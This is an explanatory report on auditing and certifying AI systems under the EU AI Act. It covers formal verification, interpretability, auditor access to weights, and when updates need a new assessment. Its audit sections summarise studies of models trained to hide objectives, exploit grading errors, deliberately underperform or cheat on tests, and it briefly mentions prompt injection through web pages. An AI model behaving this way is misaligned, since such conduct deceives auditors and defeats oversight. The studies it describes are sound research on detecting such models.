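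The design also determines whether the system keeps any data from one case to the next. The provider in the earlier example worried that its tool mixed up applicants' work histories, and 3,000 clean tests couldn't rule out 50 mix-ups a year. If the system keeps nothing from previous applications, one applicant's history can't affect another's score. The assessor has to check the whole system for this, including temporary files and the software that extracts the text, and confirm that the code matches the design, since a programming error could still carry data over.

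A system can learn in use only if some component can change the weights after release. If the weights are in a read-only file and the product contains no training code, recruiters' choices can't alter the model. If the tool stores those choices and retrieves them later, they can still alter its results, so the assessor needs a list of every place where the system can write data.

An architecture can even guarantee that a score never falls when a particular input rises. Suppose the provider changes the formula to:

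score = w₁² × skills + w₂ × years since graduation

A square is never negative, so a better skill rating can only raise an applicant's score or leave it unchanged. An applicant would therefore never lose a place on a shortlist by gaining a qualification. Engineers can build the same guarantee into larger networks by allowing no negative weights on the paths from the skill rating to the score and using only neurons whose output never falls as their input rises.

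In ordinary neural networks, increasing an input often raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest for software that proves or disproves statements about neural networks. The contest included 50 tasks on whether networks for avoiding aircraft collisions always respond in one direction when an input changes. Four of the programs found a counterexample in all 50.

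### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification means proving that a network has a property for every input in a given range, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. The property consists of a condition on the input and a condition the output must then meet. For the face-identification system, the property might be that the result for a certain photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The software proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

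No computer could try every possible image, so the software calculates with ranges. It starts with the range of each input, calculates the range of values each neuron in the first layer could produce, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. A calculated range may be too wide but must never be too narrow. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states this rule for shapes more elaborate than ranges, requiring every step to guarantee that the calculated set contains all the true outputs. If every output in that set satisfies the property, the network must satisfy it too.

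A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let x be a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and suppose the network estimates how many points the match score falls:

fall = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The provider wants to prove that the fall never exceeds 1.5 points. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives a fall of 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the limit. The limit does hold, though, because the two neurons can't both be above zero for the same x. The software therefore splits the range of x at zero and repeats the calculation for each half.

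| Range of x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The fall stays below 1.5 in both halves, which proves the property for the full range. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such overestimates can make range calculations badly wrong. Splitting corrects them, but each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce more than a million. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best programs in the contest combine range calculations (bound propagation) with splitting (branch-and-bound).

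The winning program, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the contest's sets of tasks:

| Network | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

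The collision-avoidance tasks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The winner now solves every one within two minutes. The result for the large image classifier is also impressive, though each of the 18 proofs covers changes to only one image.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to their attention mechanism, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies another non-linear function. The contest's transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 70 billion weights has about 900,000 times as many weights as the larger of them.

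Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the designers of the tasks had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the tasks could hardly expose a false proof. Elsewhere in the contest, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers' long-term goal is for programs to produce proofs that other software can check. Assessors should also require such proofs, since a faulty verifier could otherwise certify a faulty network.

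Making a model easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One image classifier trained for provable stability classified 83.5% of test images correctly. The software could prove the classification both correct and stable for only 66.0% of images when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness, so a provider would have to explain the balance it chose.

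A proof covers only the property someone has written down. If the face-identification system matches an innocent man to footage of a burglary, the software might still prove that small changes in the image never alter the match, because that property doesn't depend on the match being correct. For the CV tool, someone would have to express "qualified" as a condition on numbers, and employers use the tool partly because they have no reliable way to do that.

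Proofs about models that process text may also have little practical meaning. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, and verification software usually considers small changes to those numbers, many of which correspond to no real word. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* describes this limitation in its own method. The sentence classifiers in the contest partly avoid the problem. A language model reduces each sentence to 30 numbers, a small network classifies them, and the software verifies only the small network. The CV firm could build its tool like this and prove, for example, that a higher skill rating never lowers the final score, but the proof wouldn't show that the language model had read the CV correctly.

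### Bounds for large language models

A different kind of proof does work on large models. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that examines a model's most likely replies to a given request and adds up their probabilities. It can do this because a model assigns a probability to every possible reply. The developers ran the program on five language models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

Suppose the CV firm wants to know how likely the tool is to mention an applicant's health when it explains a score. The program examines replies with a combined probability of 98%. Replies that mention health account for 1 percentage point of that, and replies that don't account for the other 97. The program hasn't examined the remaining 2%, so the true probability of a mention is between 1% and 3%. No amount of sampling would give bounds that are certain.

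The result holds for one request, and changing a word in the CV requires a new calculation. The assessor also needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, which a commercial service may not give its customers. No one can yet prove that a language model almost never misbehaves on any realistic input. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), most formal work on transformers has concerned resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input, and adapting the methods engineers use for rare failures in other systems is still an open problem.

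### Looking at internal activity

When a model processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. An auditor with the weights can record these numbers and try to work out what they represent. The auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether, for example, a CV belongs to an older applicant. Another method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features", each ideally with one meaning.

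Even if a probe can detect age, the tool may not use it. To find out, the auditor has to intervene, for instance by suppressing the feature that seems to represent early graduation dates and scoring the same applications again. If older applicants' scores rise and the others' barely change, the feature probably contributes to the disadvantage. The provider would then know which part of the model's internal calculation to correct, which it couldn't learn from error rates.

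Such explanations can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many popular methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. An auditor can guard against this by applying the same method to a copy of the model with random weights. If the findings there are just as convincing, the method hasn't provided evidence about the real model.

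### Can auditors read single neurons?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups questioned this in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

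In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". The essay estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, though in a different model and with weaker tools. Cammarata calls the new argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations.

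Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, becomes active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

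Readable neurons would make audits easier to standardise. Two auditors who each train an autoencoder on the same model may get different features and reach different conclusions, but the neurons are part of the model, so they are the same for every auditor.

Examining a model's neurons already has some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had introduced. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Tests of a model's answers could easily miss this, so the finding is one of the better arguments for examining a model's internals.

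But knowing what single neurons do is far from enough to explain why an applicant scored 61. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the 2% to 4% of poles without an explanation number between 65,000 and 130,000. Shone and Dunlap also found in their first post that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts.

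Larger models may be harder to follow as well. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain concisely, but its sparsity figures come from one model. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons an auditor would have to follow rose about twentyfold, even though the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that no one outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

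### Do auditors find more when they have the weights?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024). They contended that auditors who can only query a model will miss faults that auditors with more access could find. With the weights, an auditor can attack the model more effectively, study its internal activity, and retrain it slightly to bring out abilities it normally doesn't show.

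Access to the weights makes it easier to find attacks on a face identification system. Suppose an auditor wants to find the smallest change to a photograph that causes a false match, and the photograph consists of 150,000 numbers. With the weights, the auditor can use a single calculation to find how a small change in each number would affect the match. The simplest way to get the same information without the weights is to change one number at a time, which takes 150,000 queries. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but having the weights is still a large advantage.

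In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to give answers that exploit known errors in the software that grades models during training. Four teams, who didn't know this, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't discover it.

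This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but less strongly than one might conclude from the score. Four teams are a very small sample, and the successful ones had the training data as well as the weights. The data alone might have been enough, since searching it could turn up documents about the grading errors. This matters because a notified body can get full access to training data much more easily than to the model.

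Another game from 2025 involved models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that query access wasn't enough to identify these models. For a much larger comparison, they then trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and most had learned not to admit it.

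The auditor was an AI agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end and succeeded if one of them was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
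|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text | No | 58.0% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary chat.

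Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate only for the models that were easiest to audit, from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the models trained most strongly against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. They still helped in some individual cases. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. With two of the tools that needed no internal access, it found the behaviour 15 times.

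Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. In one case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, a relevant clue about a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The benchmark therefore measures what a fairly weak auditor could do with the tools, and a better one might learn more from the same information. The researchers also implanted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by accident.

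The results are still evidence against the claim that auditors with the weights will reliably find more. But they support giving auditors slightly more access. The two best methods require the auditor to send text outside the usual chat format, which many commercial services don't allow. A laboratory could let an auditor do this without handing over any weights.

### The case against requiring it

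*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) responds to the demand for deeper access. It argues that auditors should always be able to query a system, because the answers show how it behaves, and that querying carries less risk than stronger access. It leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

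The practical objections are stronger. The most familiar is secrecy, although an assessor can examine weights on the maker's premises without taking a copy. Cost is harder to judge because nobody sells a standard inspection of a language model's weights. A small CV firm would have to pay for specialists and powerful computers in addition to the ordinary tests it would need anyway. The specialists are also scarce, and a notified body doesn't have to employ any.

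The most serious objection to auditing a model's internals is that nobody knows what result would be good enough. A CV-screening tool that leaves 12% of qualified older applicants off the shortlist fails if the limit is 10%, but there is no basis for deciding whether a model should fail because an inspector can't explain 3% of its neurons. Finding a feature for age raises the same problem, because a model may need to represent age to understand a CV.

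An inspection that finds nothing also can't guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviours. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant some behaviours that no practical inspection will find. Inspection can still be useful, because honest providers have no reason to do this.

Assessors can still use the weights to run stronger tests. But requiring interpretability findings for certification would be premature, because two competent assessors could examine the same model and reach different conclusions, and there is no accepted way to decide who is right.

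### What a standard would have to specify

None of the eight European standards planned for the AI Act is about a model's architecture or weights. The nearest published standard is probably ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, which describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps an assessor choose and apply a proof technique. It doesn't cover what a language model's internal activity means or set a minimum level of robustness for a CV tool or a face-identification system.

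A standard for auditing architecture and weights would need to settle at least these points:

- **What the assessor examines.** The provider would identify the exact weights file by its digital fingerprint and list the retrieval sources, memory and tools that the system uses. It would also state the numerical precision, because rounding the weights to save money can change the output.
- **Which architectural claims the provider makes.** The provider would state which inputs can reach the output, what the system keeps between cases, which components can change the weights, and any input that can only raise the score. For each claim, the standard would describe a check of the design and the code.
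- **How to state and prove a property.** The contest already has a common format, VNN-LIB, and its 2026 version can express properties that compare several runs of a network. The standard would have to define the range of inputs, require a proof that separate software can check, and count a task that runs out of time as unproved.
- **Which controls an inspection needs.** Inspectors would apply their method to a network with random weights to measure false alarms, and to models with planted faults to measure how many they miss. They would also have to confirm each finding by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on the output.
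- **What follows from a result.** The standard would say which findings require a repair, which only require further behavioural tests, and how the certificate should describe an inspection that found nothing.

Standards bodies could write the parts on identification and architectural claims now, because these parts rely on ordinary engineering. For small networks they could add formal proofs, since the tools and a common format exist. The controls for inspecting large models need more research. In *AuditBench*, the same tool could help inspectors with one group of models and hinder them with another, so inspectors' success rate on planted faults may be a poor guide to their success on the next real model.

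## When does a change after release require a new assessment?

A conformity assessment covers one version of a system, and the provider may later release another. Article 43(4) of the AI Act therefore requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if nobody sells the modified system and one customer keeps using it. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider decides whether a change is substantial.

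### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) combines three conditions:

substantial modification = a change after release + not planned in the initial assessment + (affects compliance or alters the intended purpose)

"Compliance" here means meeting the technical requirements, such as those for risk management, logging and accuracy. An unplanned redesign of the CV tool's help page affects neither compliance nor purpose, so the old assessment stands. If an unplanned update raises the wrongful-rejection rate for older applicants above the firm's limit, the firm needs a new assessment.

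The main difficulty is the word "affects", which doesn't specify a direction. An unplanned update that halves the error rate also affects how well the tool meets the accuracy requirement. Recital 128 is even broader and covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. But a recital can't override an article, and a new operating system on the firm's server might not change any scores.

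The Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to EU product law has a narrower test. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a modified product counts as new only if the original risk assessment didn't foresee the change and the change either alters the hazard or increases the risk. Under this test, a plain improvement is maintenance. This is also the more sensible reading of the AI Act, because otherwise providers would have to pay for a new assessment every time they made a system safer. However, the Blue Guide isn't binding, and it predates the Act.

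Under the guide, a manufacturer also needn't repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect. This works better for machines than for neural networks. Someone who replaces a lift's door motor needn't repeat the brake tests, but retraining a model to read Polish CVs can also change how it scores German ones. The provider would have to rerun the German tests to find out whether those scores had changed.

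The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission planned them for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming, and they don't appear to have been published by early December. The draft guidelines the Commission published in May cover only which systems are high-risk.

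Schnurr suggests that the Commission provide criteria, a typology of changes, and examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment. One possible template is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines such changes in almost identical terms. The test there is whether an update opens new routes for an attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. A similar test for the CV tool would be whether an update creates a new way to reject someone wrongly.

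### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the description to be detailed and to include the technical measures that keep the system compliant.

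Suppose the CV tool adjusted its scoring every week based on recruiters' feedback. The provider could document which weights may change, which feedback counts, and the limits on error rates, and have the tool revert to its previous version if it exceeded a limit. The weekly adjustments would then need no new assessment.

Such a plan should also exempt ordinary updates that engineers prepare and install, though this is less clear than it is for learning systems. The definition in Article 3(23) excludes foreseen and planned changes for every system, and those words would have no purpose if only learning systems could use advance plans. The doubt comes from Recital 128, which describes learning systems as "automatically adapting". A yearly retraining by the firm's staff does not fit that description.

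Neither article specifies how precise a plan must be. Almost any change would count as foreseen under a sentence such as "the provider will improve the model from time to time." Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. An assessor should accept a plan only if someone could later use it to reject an update, so it must name the change, the test and the result that would count as a failure.

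### The American version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea further. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

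The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends three parts. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the software to accept scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | Collect 1,000 new scans per scanner, keep the test scans out of training, release only if the software finds at least 92% of bleeds on each scanner, and tell users what has changed |
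| Impact assessment | Explain the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls the risks, and how the changes might affect one another |

The guidance covers both automatic changes and those engineers install, so it avoids the uncertainty in Europe about yearly retraining. It also recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, all within the device's intended use, so a general promise to improve the device from time to time would not qualify.

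The greatest difference is who approves the plan. FDA reviewers examine it before the device goes on sale, whereas the CV tool's provider would write its own plan and accept it under internal control. FDA approval means the reviewers accepted the method, but only data on the updated device can show whether the next version was as good as the first.

### What a notified body does with a change

Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, which the European Commission reproduces in full, the maker of the face-identification system must tell its notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The maker must also report any such change that it discovers has already happened. The notified body can then require a new conformity assessment, or it can assess only the change and, if it approves, issue a supplement to the certificate.

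Suppose the maker retrains the system on night footage, and the share of faces it misses at night falls from 30% to 18%. The notified body would probably check the new data and tests, confirm that daylight results hadn't worsened, and issue a supplement. If the maker wanted to sell the same software for recognising emotions, the intended purpose would change, and the notified body should require a new assessment.

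Point 3.4 has a separate rule for the quality management system. The provider must report any intended change to the approved procedures, or to the list of AI systems they cover, to the notified body, which decides whether the procedures still satisfy Article 17 or need reassessment. A provider planning to move its testing to a subcontractor would have to report this even if the software stayed the same.

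Point 4.7 fits poorly with predetermined changes. It covers "any change" that could affect compliance, with no exception for planned ones. Read literally, it would require the maker to submit every planned update for assessment, although Article 43(4) exempts these updates from a new conformity assessment. The notified body has already assessed the plan, so it could reasonably treat updates that follow the plan as approved, but it would be safer for the maker to get this in writing. The annex also sets no deadline for the notified body's decision, which could be a problem if the change is an urgent security repair.

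A different rule applies to AI in regulated products. For these, the amended Article 43(3), in the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, applies point 3 of Annex VII, including point 3.4, but not point 4.7. Changes to the product itself therefore fall under the product's own law.

Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation has a very similar rule for the riskiest medical devices. The notified body must approve changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use, and it decides whether they require a new assessment or a supplement. For radio equipment that has gone through type examination, the manufacturer reports modifications that may affect conformity with the essential requirements, and the notified body adds its approval to the original certificate.

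The medical rule refers to safety and performance, not to the AI Act's requirements. If a manufacturer reduced the logging in its surgical software, the device might be as safe as before and the medical rule might not apply. Article 43(4) would still require a new assessment if the reduction affected compliance with Article 12, but the manufacturer alone would decide whether it did. The amended article makes the AI requirements part of the product assessment, so the better reading is that the duty to report changes also covers those requirements. It would be safer for the guidelines to say so.

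### Five changes to the CV tool

**A different cut-off.** The tool shortlists applicants who score at least 64. The provider lets employers choose any cut-off from 60 to 64, states this range in the documentation, and tests both ends:

| Cut-off | Under 50, wrongly rejected | 50 or over, wrongly rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| 64 | 7% | 8% | 1 point |

An employer that moves the cut-off to 62 makes a change the provider planned, so it isn't a substantial modification. But the two tests don't prove that 62 is within the firm's limits, which are 10% for each rate and 2 points for the gap. A higher cut-off can only reject more people, so at 62 the younger group's rate must be between 4% and 7% and the older group's between 5% and 8%, all below 10%. The gap, however, could be as large as 4 points, if the older group's rate were already 8% and the younger group's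 still 4%. The firm therefore has to test the values in between too. If the settings page allows a cut-off of 70 that the documentation never mentions, the provider foresaw the change in one sense but nobody assessed it, and the Act leaves open whether it is a substantial modification.

Every January the firm retrains the part of the tool that calculates the score, using the previous year's applications. This is a planned change if the documentation describes the data, the method and the limits. If an update exceeds a limit, the firm must either discard it or treat it as a possible substantial modification.

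If each update is compared only with the previous version, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the plan allows an update if the age gap is no more than half a point larger than in the previous version. The gap starts at 1 point and grows by 0.4 points a year. Every update passes, but the gap reaches 2.2 points after three years and 3 points after five. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would prevent this. Schnurr proposes a similar safeguard for updates in general, periodically checking whether many small changes together amount to a substantial one, though he would weigh it against the extra work. The Act requires neither safeguard. The firm would also need a much larger test set to notice a yearly change of 0.4 points.

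**A new language.** The firm assessed the tool on German and English CVs and now wants it to accept Polish ones. The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so if the instructions limit the tool to German and English, adding Polish probably changes the purpose. If they mention only "CVs", the firm can argue that the purpose is the same, but it would still have to check whether the change affects accuracy.

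The overall error rate could hide a much higher rate for CVs in the new language. If Polish CVs make up 5% of the 10,000 applications from qualified people each year, and the tool wrongly rejects 18% of them, the overall rate rises only from 7.2% to about 7.7%. That is within the 10% limit, but 90 qualified Polish-speaking applicants lose a place on a shortlist, compared with 36 at the old rate. The firm should treat the new language as a substantial modification unless it had planned and tested for it. The text doesn't specify how far a provider can extend a system within one listed use without a new assessment. Schnurr raises the same question about a tool assessed for entry-level jobs that an employer starts using for every vacancy.

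If the laboratory replaces the general-purpose model on which the tool runs, the CV firm has to judge the effect of the change, even if it has written no new code. The firm is the provider of the whole tool, and the Act doesn't exempt changes that come from a supplier.

A new model can have the same error rate as the old one but make different errors. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 720 people a year with either model, but only 430 of them are the same people. The change would put 290 qualified applicants on a shortlist and take 290 others off. The tool's compliance, measured by rates, is unaffected, but the new errors might be concentrated in a group that the firm never measured, such as people with foreign degrees. The firm could plan for new models by listing the tests each must pass, but the Act doesn't specify whether a provider can "foresee" a model that didn't exist at the time of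 the assessment. A plan with strict tests should count as foreseeing the change. Otherwise every tool built on a rented model would need a new assessment whenever the laboratory retired the old one.

**A new tool.** The firm lets the system search the web for an applicant's professional profile. According to Schnurr, adding external tools that let a system act more autonomously can affect compliance. Web search affects several requirements here, because web pages can reveal an applicant's age or illness, a malicious page can contain instructions aimed at the language model, and the log now has to record what the system found. Any earlier proof that only approved facts could reach the score no longer holds.

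This is the clearest case of the five for a new assessment, unless the firm had assessed web search from the start. A tool that only reads from a public register of qualifications would be harder to decide. The Act has no separate rule for tools, so the provider has to work out what each tool allows the system to see and do.

Agents make this harder because they may combine permitted tools in ways nobody planned. Nannini and colleagues treat stored memories and adjustments during a task as a form of adaptation, even though the model's weights stay the same. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. This conclusion is strict, but it follows from the definition, because a provider that can't tell how an agent's behaviour has changed can't show that the behaviour stayed within the plan.

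### When the change is in another system

A system's risks can change even if nobody modifies it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of each operation. A second uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how sensitive a patient's alarms should be after surgery. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan that its assessor has approved.

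Suppose the recalibration moves 100 of 1,000 patients from high risk to low risk. The alarm system now monitors those 100 less closely. The alarm system's maker changed nothing, and the recalibration wasn't a substantial modification, so the definition doesn't require anyone to reassess the combination. The hospital can see all three systems, but it didn't build them. As a partial remedy, a change plan could list the systems known to use the output and require a warning to their makers before an update.

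Software companies often try out a new version by sending a small share of users to it and comparing the results. If the CV firm did this with one application in twenty, an unassessed version would score 2,500 applications a year. Schnurr notes that this might count as research on the new version or as use of the modified system, and only use could require a new assessment. The Act sets out a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A firm can avoid the question by letting the new version score the same CVs in the background while recruiters see only the old scores.

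### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to whoever makes certain changes. As datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, sums up the rule, this can happen to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties in three ways:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
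- They change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The original assessment covered none of these changes. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification, so it becomes the provider of the modified tool and has to assess it, write the documentation and sign the declaration. The original provider is no longer responsible for that version, though it generally has to provide information and access.

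A retailer is ill-equipped to do this work because it didn't train the model and may have no engineers. It may not realise it has become a provider. The Act also doesn't seem to require the retailer to tell the original provider about the change, so the company that would recognise the problem may never hear about it.

The boundary is harder to find with general-purpose assistants. An employer that builds a CV-ranking tool on one clearly becomes a provider. But suppose a company gives all its staff a chatbot, and a few recruiters use it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates' skills. The company never decided to use the chatbot for recruitment, and the chatbot has no original assessment to compare the change with. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. A high threshold would let an employer rank applicants with an unassessed chatbot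 as long as it had no written policy of doing so. How recruiters regularly use the output is a better test than whether management approved that use.

The CV firm could also become the provider of a general-purpose model if it retrained the laboratory's model heavily enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a small firm would be unlikely to reach. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticises this threshold because some modifications substantially change a model's behaviour and risks with little computing power. This matters less for the CV tool because the firm is already responsible for the finished system, however little computing power it used to alter the model.

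### Is it still the same system?

Recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as "a new AI system". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, takes this literally and asks when an AI system remains the same one over time.

Ferrario's answer builds on a theory of artefacts by Carrara and Vermaas. An AI system remains the same system as long as three things don't change: the function it is designed to perform, the commitments that define its proper functioning, such as accuracy and fairness, and the overall level at which it meets them. Ferrario argues that the Act already contains most of this test. The intended purpose corresponds to the function, and the requirements checked in the assessment correspond to the commitments. The Act lacks a single measure of the overall level.

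One of Ferrario's cases is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the system every night for a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The system's accuracy is stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's criterion, the new constraints and explanations change the commitments, so the old system has ceased to exist unless the provider had planned for these additions.

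That result is too strict for a regulator. Article 9 may require a provider to add a fairness constraint when it discovers a new risk, and treating every such repair as creating a new system would discourage repairs. The criterion also requires the level to stay the same, so a marked improvement would violate it, as would a decline. Ferrario relaxes this requirement by dividing the level into a few broad bands, so that small fluctuations don't count. Fixed bands would also catch the slow drift in the retraining example, since a series of small steps eventually crosses a boundary.

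The proposal to combine all the commitments into one indicator is riskier. Suppose the CV tool scores 90 out of 100 for both accuracy and fairness, and the provider has set a minimum of 88 for each. After an update, accuracy is 96 and fairness is 86. The average rises to 91, although fairness has fallen below the provider's minimum. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one respect could be tolerable if the others remain high. The Act doesn't allow this exchange, because a system has to meet every requirement. A provider could define the bands so that each commitment has its own minimum, but then the combined indicator would add little.

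The legal test also has to establish only whether the evidence from the old assessment still supports the declaration, not whether the system is still the same. The evidence may hold for some requirements and not for others. For example, a new screen for recruiters might call for new tests of human oversight while leaving the accuracy results valid. A supplement to a certificate can cover only the affected requirements, whereas asking whether the system is the same gives one answer for the whole system.

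Ferrario's other argument is stronger. The Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If an authority finds a fault in one CV tool, it needs to know whether the order to correct it also covers a version that another company sells under a different name. An airport faces a similar question when it receives offers for two face-recognition systems built on the same models and one costs more because it runs faster. Since July 2026, the exemption for older systems has depended on this kind of judgement.

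### Systems already on the market

The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) applies to a "type and model" and ends when the design changes significantly. Drawings and part numbers define a lift's type, but the amendment doesn't define the type for software that each employer runs with a different cut-off and a different set of past hires for comparison.

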